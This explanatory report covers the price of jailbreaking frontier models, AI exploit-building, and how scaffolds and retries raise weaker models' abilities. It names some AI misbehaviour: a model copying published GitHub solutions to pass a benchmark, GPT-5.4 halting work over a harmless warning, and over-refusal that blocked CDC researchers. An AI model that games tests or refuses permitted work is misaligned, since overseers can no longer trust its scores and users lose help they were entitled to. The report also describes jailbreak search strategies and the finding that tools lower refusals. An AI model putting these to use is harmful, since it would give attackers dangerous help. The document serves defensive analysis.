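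The partial results point towards the second possibility. In Codex, GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on only one flaw, the same one it went on to exploit. If it had been close to success on many others, some of those runs should have got that far too. But nobody has published the 60-run experiment, and neither benchmark tested a weaker model with a scaffold made for building exploits. Wang and colleagues made one attempt per task without specialised exploitation tools, and they accept that more attempts, better instructions or such tools might raise the scores. There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could not match Mythos Preview by working longer in Claude Code, but weaker evidence that it could not do so with the best scaffold and budget a determined user could put together.

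### What newer models can do

By the summer, general models had improved a lot. The table combines Anthropic's July and September tests, all run with safeguards off. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are general models, and the two Mythos models are restricted. The last two rows come from Anthropic's own test on about 830 entry points into open-source programs, where the model has to find a flaw without hints and then exploit it.

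| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| Open-source programs: share of trials in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source programs: targets it took full control of | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |

The open-source test is the clearest evidence that finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills. Opus 5 and both Mythos models found flaws about equally often, yet Mythos 5.1 took full control of four times as many targets as Opus 5. Greater general ability may not be the only cause. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and Anthropic presents the model's weaker exploit-building as deliberate. Time also matters. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that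 on ExploitGym the model stays close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but falls behind with six.

Even so, Opus 5 is a general model that can build full exploits for a defended browser engine, which almost no public model could do in May. OpenAI reports a similar advance. By its figures, quoted by the security vendor Penligent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. The score counts partial progress toward an exploit, so a model can do well without finishing many. When OpenAI tested Sol on Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and built parts of exploits but did not produce a complete working chain by itself. Penligent also reports that OpenAI's restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, does better than Sol on ExploitGym, though not on every test.

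Attackers often get into company networks more through old software, bad settings and reused passwords than through difficult exploits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks that had these weaknesses and no active defenders, and Anthropic published the findings with its July results. The institute judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, poorly defended networks. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack in eight of ten attempts. Only Mythos Preview had ever completed another, on an industrial control system, and it did so in three of ten.

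Opus 5's safeguards block ordinary users from building exploits, as Fable's do. The May results about weaker models are weak evidence of how hard it is to get past such a filter.

Some of the newest evidence also suggests that finding flaws depends more on the model than the replications implied. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of nine models on 21 logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing. Anthropic gave every model the same review method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models recognised many of the older bugs from training, which accounts for part of the difference. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, those three models found zero, one and five.

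The gap is smaller for known flaws in general. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. But Help Net Security also relays an unnamed security firm's report that every other leading model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Hints can matter more than the choice of model. In the logic-bug test, Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule to check.

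For exploits, the widest gap is now between the leading companies' models and open-weight ones. *php2shell*, from the security research company Hacktron, describes a small test from the autumn. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for recent flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, and asked them to adapt it to a different, isolated target, which is easier than writing an exploit from scratch. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. Two of the three open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never completed the first step. The third, GLM 5.3, ran code on a local copy but had not broken into the target after more than 20 hours.

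## The case that restrictions raise the price of misuse

Fable 5 and Opus 5 can both build exploits, so the only obstacle for an ordinary user is their safeguards. People who value restrictions as a deterrent accept that some attackers will get through, and they judge a safeguard by how much money, skill and time it takes to beat. Anthropic takes this position on its own products and doubts that anyone can make a model fully immune to jailbreaks. When it launched Fable 5, it said it wanted to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could step in before anyone used one at scale.

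### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to measure that price in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes how the team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The team tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations on each of four public models. The software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester assembled the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

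The 360 test requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking, with 72 requests in each domain. Half were technical questions with little innocent use, and half were plainly harmful. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of those, the team tried it on 24 more, and if it passed that round too, on all 72. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of a domain's requests.

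| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 in hacking alone, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI also tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak for either.

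FAR.AI doesn't sell any of these models, but it tests unreleased ones for many developers, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, which also published a safeguard standard alongside the ranking. A wide gap between models strengthens the case for such a standard.

The lowest prices probably understate what a real attacker would pay, because they are the total bill divided by the number of jailbreaks found, many of which may be variations on one idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost for an attacker who screens candidate jailbreaks cheaply and then checks the promising ones until one proves reliable. For hacking, the estimate is $206 on Grok 4.5 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost anyone could still afford.

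FAR.AI's publicity overstates its data in two places. The announcement says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain. However, the count includes any jailbreak that is universal in even one domain, and random search found none that was universal in biology on any of the four models. The headline of the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims that Fable 5 and Sol "did not fail once", but Sol answered one of the 72 hacking requests without any jailbreak when the testers repeated each request ten times.

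The biology result is also less certain than it looks. Human reviewers found that the automated grader had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, which is below the bar. Some attacks still cleared it, since the expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol, because reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from two closely related models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

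### What a failed search can prove

FAR.AI estimated the $14,200 price of a Fable 5 jailbreak from the failure of its attacks, and never paid that amount for one. If a fraction p of all possible attacks would work on a model, the chance that 1,000 random attacks all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If one attack in 100 worked, this chance would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so 1,000 failures in a row practically rule that out. If three attacks in 1,000 worked, it would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three attacks in 1,000 work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of failures.

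An attacker picking at random would then need at least about 333 tries on average (1,000 ÷ 3). If each try cost an illustrative $40, the average bill would be at least $13,300. FAR.AI's own calculation also allows for cheap screening and for attacks that closely resemble one another.

The result is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three attacks in 1,000 worked, someone who could afford only 33 tries would still have about a 9% chance of finding one. The bound depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, and 2,000 failures would have roughly doubled it. The paper gives the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 as for every domain on Fable 5, so the figure cannot show how far Fable 5's strength exceeds what this amount of testing could detect. The bound applies only to attacks picked at random from FAR.AI's pool.

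### Skilled and persistent attackers

Random search simulates an attacker with good software but no judgement. When an expert chose the techniques, 77% of attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. FAR.AI describes this as a roughly tenfold increase in the number of jailbreaks found, but the expert had half as many tries. The expert's success rate per try was about 12 times higher on Grok and 26 times higher on Gemini. An attacker with that skill would need about two tries to find a universal jailbreak for Gemini, while a random searcher would need about 56.

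The expert's 500 attacks on Fable 5 and Sol all failed too, but they were fixed in advance. The team left out methods that adjust the attack based on the model's responses, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues think such methods can work against well-defended models when fixed attacks fail. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

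Cisco, which sells security products, has tested whether persistence makes attacks more successful. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes nearly 7,000 attacks on 15 closed models in which the attacker could build on earlier answers. Against Claude models, a few percent of single prompts succeeded, compared with 11–16% of these longer attacks. The success rate of the longer attacks rose to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4 and reached 88% against one setting of Grok 4.1 Fast. The tests predate Fable 5, and one successful attack does not show that the attacker could unlock a whole domain. They still show that testing with single prompts, or even fixed sequences of prompts, can make a model look safer than it is.

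GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but by early August Barton-Cooper and Gleave had reported a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had it tested by people who could adapt their attacks. A bug bounty, which invites outsiders to break a system, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The outside testing organisations Anthropic hired also found none on long, multi-step tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first session. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak suggest that finding one would take at least 333 hours on average, or about eight weeks of full-time work. That estimate assumes every tester's hour is equally productive, but a few exceptional people probably make most of the discoveries.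 The institute's quick progress is consistent with this.

The bypass that led to the export-control order in June doesn't contradict the bounty result, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an alleged narrow jailbreak. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had tightened its filter, so FAR.AI probably faced a stronger defence against hacking requests than the bounty hunters did.

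Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers broke every system they tried, but that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's capability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. This supports the idea that developers can make misuse harder by spending money on safeguards, although seven hours is still a short time for a criminal group.

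A newer ranking, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives odds instead of prices. It puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 of them for an even chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, and 11 against Neon. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, but these odds show that the best current safeguards still fail regularly against good attacks.

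Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests. In one set of contest figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models, and only 1,179 of those people ever succeeded. Most people motivated enough to enter therefore failed, as one would expect if breaking a model takes a lot of skill. Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. Its co-founder Zico Kolter is also on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the company says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

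### Costs that the bill leaves out

FAR.AI counted only what the models' makers charge for use, but a real attacker also risks being noticed. At 333 tries with eight requests each, an attacker searching at random would send Fable 5 nearly 2,700 dangerous requests before the first likely success. That would give Anthropic many chances to notice the pattern and close the account.

Developers may have more time to react to biological misuse than to hacking. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI reasoned that someone making a biological weapon would have to keep asking questions for weeks or months, so getting past a filter once would not be enough. Hacking can go much faster. In Hacktron's PHP test, Mythos 5.1 needed only a few hours.

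Detection may also come too late. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into hundreds of ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI banned accounts, but experts who read some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate. A ban makes it harder for a user to ask more questions, but it doesn't take back the answers they already have.

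The larger weakness in the price argument is that someone has to discover a universal jailbreak only once, after which others can copy it for free. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A copied attack may not work for long, because developers block prompts that circulate widely. But some developers respond slowly, if at all. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. If a developer doesn't fix a published jailbreak, people can keep using it no matter how hard it was to find.

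### The cheapest model that will do

An attacker can use any model that has the capability they want, so the price of that capability is the lowest price among those models. If the same hacking help costs over $14,200 to extract from Fable 5 and $206 from Grok 4.5, an attacker can get it for $206, and a better filter on Fable 5 would not change that. FAR.AI makes this argument itself and warns that attackers can shop around.

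FAR.AI's test design makes the problem look worse. To decide what a harmful answer should contain, the team first put every request to a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro and listed the key information in its replies. An open-weight model had therefore already given the kind of answer the testers wanted from Fable 5. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, and a jailbroken model may answer less well than usual. Fable 5's answers might be better, but the test could not show by how much.

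Users don't need a jailbreak for some open-weight models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of its offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on such tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

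The strongest safeguards therefore protect only capabilities that less guarded models lack. For Fable 5, these still include building some difficult exploits. None of the three open-weight models in Hacktron's test broke into the target, so an attacker who needed that skill would have had to get past a leading company's safeguards or find an expert. For questions that DeepSeek or GLM can answer well, Fable 5's filter mainly affects which company's model the attacker uses. The set of protected capabilities shrinks whenever a less guarded model gains one of them.

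### Whether a shared minimum would close the gap

FAR.AI proposes to address the weakest-model problem by improving the weakest models. Its Minimal Standard requires a model to resist attacks that anyone can readily build from the listed techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that developers could meet this standard with defences their competitors already use, and that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

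FAR.AI's data suggest that Google and SpaceXAI could make their models harder to jailbreak by extending their biology filters to hacking requests. When testers sent requests without a jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 rejected between 81% and 100% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of the hacking requests. Biology was also the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Filters don't fully explain why models resist jailbreaks, because Sol resisted every chemical attack although it rejected few chemical requests in advance.

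Layered safeguards help when one layer fails. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, describes an early version of Astra that rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening when its classifiers were turned off. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI fixed the model's own refusals after SecureBio reported the problem.

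A minimum standard could also make models less useful. FAR.AI counted harmful requests that got through but not harmless ones that safeguards blocked, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place. Fable 5 rejected all 360 requests before answering, but its filters also blocked many ordinary biology requests. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

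SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures both kinds of error and repeats the test after release. In early November, the share of harmless biology requests that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A standard has to measure more than resistance to detect such an improvement, and it has to repeat the test after launch to detect later changes in either direction.

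Open-weight models are harder to bring under a standard, because Z.ai can filter only its own hosted service and cannot recall downloaded copies of GLM-5.2. If Google and SpaceXAI matched the defences of Fable 5 and Sol, attackers would lose two easy sources of advanced help. For any task that a downloadable model can do equally well, they would still need only the computing time to run it.

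## How far scaffolding can stand in for a stronger model

Weaker models in good scaffolds found some of the same software flaws as Mythos, but they gained little from longer runs when the task was to build exploits. The difference arises partly because retrying helps a great deal with tasks that a model sometimes completes but not at all with tasks it never completes.

### What a scaffold adds

Besides retrying, checking results and calling tools, a scaffold can divide a long job among several copies of the model, so each works on a smaller problem. It can also keep notes in files, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

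Only some of these additions help. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them by adding them one at a time to a minimal scaffold and running it on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks that each require the model to write a whole program. The additions that helped most reliably were better tools for reading and editing files, and helper copies of the model that each had one job suited to the task, such as a final review. Helpers with general roles could lower the score, as could compressing the record of earlier work. Together, the additions raised the scores of two strong open-weight models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 7.4 and 6.2 percentage points.

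### The arithmetic of retries

If a model completes a task with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 2%, 18 tries give 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. Eighteen tries with this model are therefore about as likely to succeed as one try with a model that succeeds 30% of the time, and they cost less in total if each costs less than an eighteenth as much. If p is zero, the chance of success is zero for any number of tries.

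Long tasks widen the gap between weak and strong models because every step is another chance to fail. On a task with five steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes with probability 0.5⁵, or 3%. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Now suppose a scaffold checks every step and lets the weak model try each one up to four times. The model's chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and its chance of finishing the task rises to 0.9375⁵, or 72%, which is higher than the strong model's chance without retries. Without a check on each step, the user would have to run the whole task 41 times for the same 72% chance of at least one success, and would still need a way to recognise a successful run.

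| Five-step task | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Weak model, one try per step | 3% |
| Strong model, one try per step | 59% |
| Weak model, up to four tries per step, perfect check | 72% |
| The same, but the check passes one bad step in five | 35% |
| The same with a perfect check, but the model gets one step right only 2% of the time | 6% |
| The same with a perfect check, but one step is beyond the model | 0% |
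| Strong model, up to four tries per step, perfect check | Over 99.9% |

A poor check takes away much of the gain. If the checker wrongly passes one bad step in five, each try has a 50% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being wrong but accepted, and a 40% chance of leading to another try. The chance of getting the step right within four tries is 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³), or about 81%, and the chance of getting five steps in a row right is only 35%. Research on real models supports this. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites one study in which repeated sampling solved more problems, but only for users who could pick out the correct answer, and another in which models asked to correct themselves without outside feedback sometimes did worse.

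The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. A model's 2% success rate could be an average over two kinds of task, with a 4% success rate on half of them and zero on the rest. In 100 independent tries at a steady 2%, the model would solve 87% of the tasks, but with this mixture it would solve 49%, and more tries could never raise that above 50%. Changing the scaffold between tries may help, because different scaffolds can succeed on different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares two scaffolds for a Qwen model on 570 cases. On 75 cases the model usually succeeded only with the first scaffold, and on 59 only with the second. The totals were similar, but a user who ran both scaffolds and could recognise the right answer would have solved more cases than with either alone.

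A very hard step and an impossible one can look the same in a short test. If the weak model gets one of the five steps right only 2% of the time, four tries per step give it a 6% chance of finishing. Allowing 100 tries at that step would raise the chance to 67%, but if the step were impossible, the chance would be zero however many tries were allowed. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 added almost no successes after its first half hour. This suggests that it faced steps it could not do, but very hard steps could have produced the same result.

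Retries should help more in hacking than in biology because a program can quickly confirm whether an exploit worked, as ExploitBench's grader did. Testing a laboratory protocol usually means carrying it out, which takes materials, skill and often weeks. In hacking, a weaker model is more likely to be held back by a step it cannot do than by the difficulty of checking the result.

### Tests that change only the scaffold

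In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) ran six models on office tasks in imitation versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. All six ran in the same agent software, first with no added help and then with guides to each service's commands and ten general rules. The help raised their success rates from 0–8% to 39–63%. The top five models then scored between 53% and 63%, with no statistically significant differences among them. Li and colleagues conclude that scaffolding mattered more than the choice of model on these tasks.

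The size of the gain is misleading because the models initially lacked instructions for operating the services. Agents without the guides made over a thousand errors by inventing commands, and many runs ended within three steps. Li and colleagues call the starting score an information floor, meaning that it reflects missing instructions rather than missing ability. They also refined the help on the tasks they used for the final test, so it might be less effective on new ones. The success rate comes from only 20 tasks, too few to separate models of similar strength.

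No combination of model and scaffold completed two of the benchmark's tasks. One required the agent to read a staff schedule, check it against a calendar, follow a chat about swapped shifts and post a new rota. But each combination had only five tries, and an agent with a 10% chance of success on each try would fail all five 59% of the time. The tasks may therefore be very hard for the models rather than impossible.

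*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. It tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and differences between tasks 32%. Scaffolds had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Most of the scores were already above 90%, so a better scaffold had little room to raise them.

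The two results are compatible because the studies measured different changes. ClawsBench compared agents that lacked basic instructions with agents that had them, while Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that could all read files, edit code and run commands. Adding a working scaffold to a bare model can therefore change the result completely, while switching between good scaffolds often changes it only a little. A user with a commercial coding agent already has most of the gain from adding a scaffold. Even without the guides, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the ClawsBench tasks in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 1% in the plainer agent software.

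Changing the scaffold still matters in some comparisons. On the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test, Hu and colleagues found that one model's scores differed by 19.4 points between the best and worst scaffolds, while the scores of Claude models in one scaffold differed by 22.8 points. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a survey of 66 combinations in which the ranking of models changed with the scaffold. A model does not always score best in its developer's own scaffold. In *From Evidence to Action*, DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its own scaffold than in a neutral one, but GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own.

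### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

Scaffolds might narrow the gap between weak and strong models, because a strong model may already plan, check its work and take notes without being told to. Hu and colleagues found this pattern when models repaired reported bugs. A more advanced scaffold called OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model. On larger and more open-ended programming tasks, the pattern reversed, and only the more capable models could make good use of a complex scaffold.

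Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this. He tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 points, compared with only 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may account for part of the difference.

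Rodionov's experiment comes closest to testing whether scaffolding can substitute for a stronger model. He ran two models on 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to work out the rules, using a general scaffold and one specialised for these games. The specialised scaffold organised the agent's records and controlled when the agent restarted a level, but supplied no extra rules or solutions. The scores below reflect both how many levels the agent completed and how few moves it needed. Cost is measured in tokens, weighted roughly by price.

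| Model and reasoning setting | General scaffold | Specialised scaffold | Gain in points | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 6.8 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.7 | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8.3 | 1.7 times |

On these games, a specialised scaffold made up for the difference between two models. GPT-5.5 in the specialised scaffold scored 71.1, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol in the general one at the same reasoning setting, but used nearly four times as many weighted tokens. When Sol also got the specialised scaffold, it led GPT-5.5 by 21 points. The first comparison matters most to someone who only needs to reach a fixed level of ability. A defender who has to stay ahead of attackers would care more about the second, because approved users of a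 restricted model can build scaffolds too.

At its maximum setting, Sol had only 10.4 points left to gain, and the specialised scaffold secured 79% of them. At GPT-5.5's lower setting, the scaffold secured 35% of the 72.4 points available. Sol's smaller gain in points therefore does not necessarily mean that stronger models benefit less from scaffolding. Rodionov treats the idea that stronger models will outgrow hand-built scaffolds as a hypothesis, and the strongest model he tested still benefited from one.

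The instructions for both scaffolds already included restarting after a lost game, but the models did not follow them reliably. When Rodionov used a short script to restart games instead, the general scaffold closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap with the specialised one, depending on the model and setting. A scaffold can correct this kind of failure without improving the model's reasoning, although the extra computation may also have contributed to the gain.

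Scaffolds can also give a weaker model some of a stronger model's understanding of a task. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which a strong model studied a task and built a scaffold for a weaker one, which then performed closer to the level of much stronger models. The paper describes this as moving the reasoning to an earlier stage, since the strong model works out the task's structure once and the weaker model follows it. If the same method works for restricted tasks, one person with the necessary expertise, or with access to a restricted model, could write a scaffold that many others reuse. The scaffold would still fail at any step that the weaker model has to work out for itself and cannot.

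### Scaffold gains measured as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for gains from scaffolding and similar enhancements. This unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

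To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, the researchers measure the score of a model trained with computation C, both with and without the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement, and divide C′ by C. If a scaffold lets a model match one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. They therefore estimate that the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests as much as increasing its training computation more than 20-fold would have. Training it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

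Most of the enhancements surveyed had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. A scaffold that let copies of a model divide up work and learn from mistakes had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but cost about 80 times as much to run. Choosing the best of 100 candidate answers to a maths problem had a gain of more than 26 and cost about 200 times as much to run. These costs could be acceptable to someone who needs one difficult answer, but not to a company that has to answer millions of questions.

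The figures are a poor guide to what a user can add today. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers that introduced the enhancements. A gain of 20 in arithmetic also doesn't mean the model matches one with 20 times the training at everything else. Some of the methods required further training, which users of a closed model can do only if the developer allows it. Developers have since built other methods, including web search and step-by-step reasoning, into their products, so users cannot get the same improvement by adding them again.

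The paper's argument about who can make these improvements has held up better. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so only a few organisations can do it, but a much larger group can afford to write a scaffold or pay for more attempts. A developer that withholds a model can therefore slow the spread of its abilities, but cannot control all the ways outsiders improve the models they already have.

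### Refusals inside a scaffold

A weaker model is useful for a restricted task only if it agrees to help, and a scaffold may change how often it refuses. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models without a scaffold and in three different ones. The first let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised its answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered each part in a separate model call and combined the results.

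Most of the study measured bias, truthfulness and flattery, but one of its four benchmarks tested refusals, using 375 harmless requests and 125 unsafe ones. Adding the critic barely changed how often the models refused harmless requests (32.0%, against 30.9% without a scaffold), while map-reduce lowered that rate by 13.7 points. But the models did not always get better at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones. Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

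Gringras also reports that map-reduce lowered overall safety scores by 7.3 points, but this is weak evidence about refusals. Much of the drop came from multiple-choice tests in which the separate calls often did not include the answer options. Gringras did not test hacking or weapons-related requests.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found a much larger change when the tools could carry out the harmful request. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks in conversation and in an agent setting. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Refusals fell once the relevant tools were available, even if the model was supposed to reply in words, and fell further when the instructions told it to act. Refusal rates were between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points lower with tools and instructions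 to act than in conversation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94% to 10%, while Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 94% to 78%.

Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the tools. Gringras gave models a calculator, a notepad and a way to search the question, none of which could do harm. The agents that Rodríguez and colleagues tested could have acted on the request. A model that refuses reliably in a chat window may therefore refuse less reliably in the kind of scaffold an attacker would use.

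These results concern only the refusals that developers train into a model. None of the eight models had a separate safety classifier of the kind Anthropic runs on every Fable request, so the study does not show that scaffolds weaken Fable's filters. It is more relevant to general models that rely mainly on trained refusals. For open-weight models, the drop in refusals matters less because a user can retrain the model to stop refusing.

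A scaffold can also cause refusals. In one ClawsBench setup, GPT-5.4 stopped work in 39 runs after a warning that the imitation service had no login check. In Codex, it received the same warning and kept working.

### What a capability score leaves out

Developers often use capability tests to decide whether to restrict a model, but poor elicitation can make a model score below its actual ability. Starace cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. He also says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent two to three engineer-weeks improving the scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less time on the others. METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds on what the models can do.

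Uneven effort on scaffolding can distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. If a company tunes its scaffold for a new restricted model and runs an older general model in a standard one, the gap will look too wide, and it will look too narrow if the general model has the better scaffold. On ExploitBench, for instance, GPT-5.5 reached full code execution only in OpenAI's own scaffold. Testing every model in one simple scaffold removes this difference in effort, but that scaffold may still suit some models better than others.

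A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model didn't cheat. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access in their programming test, one leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. So although a scaffold with more tools can draw out more of a model's ability, it can also give the model more ways to cheat.

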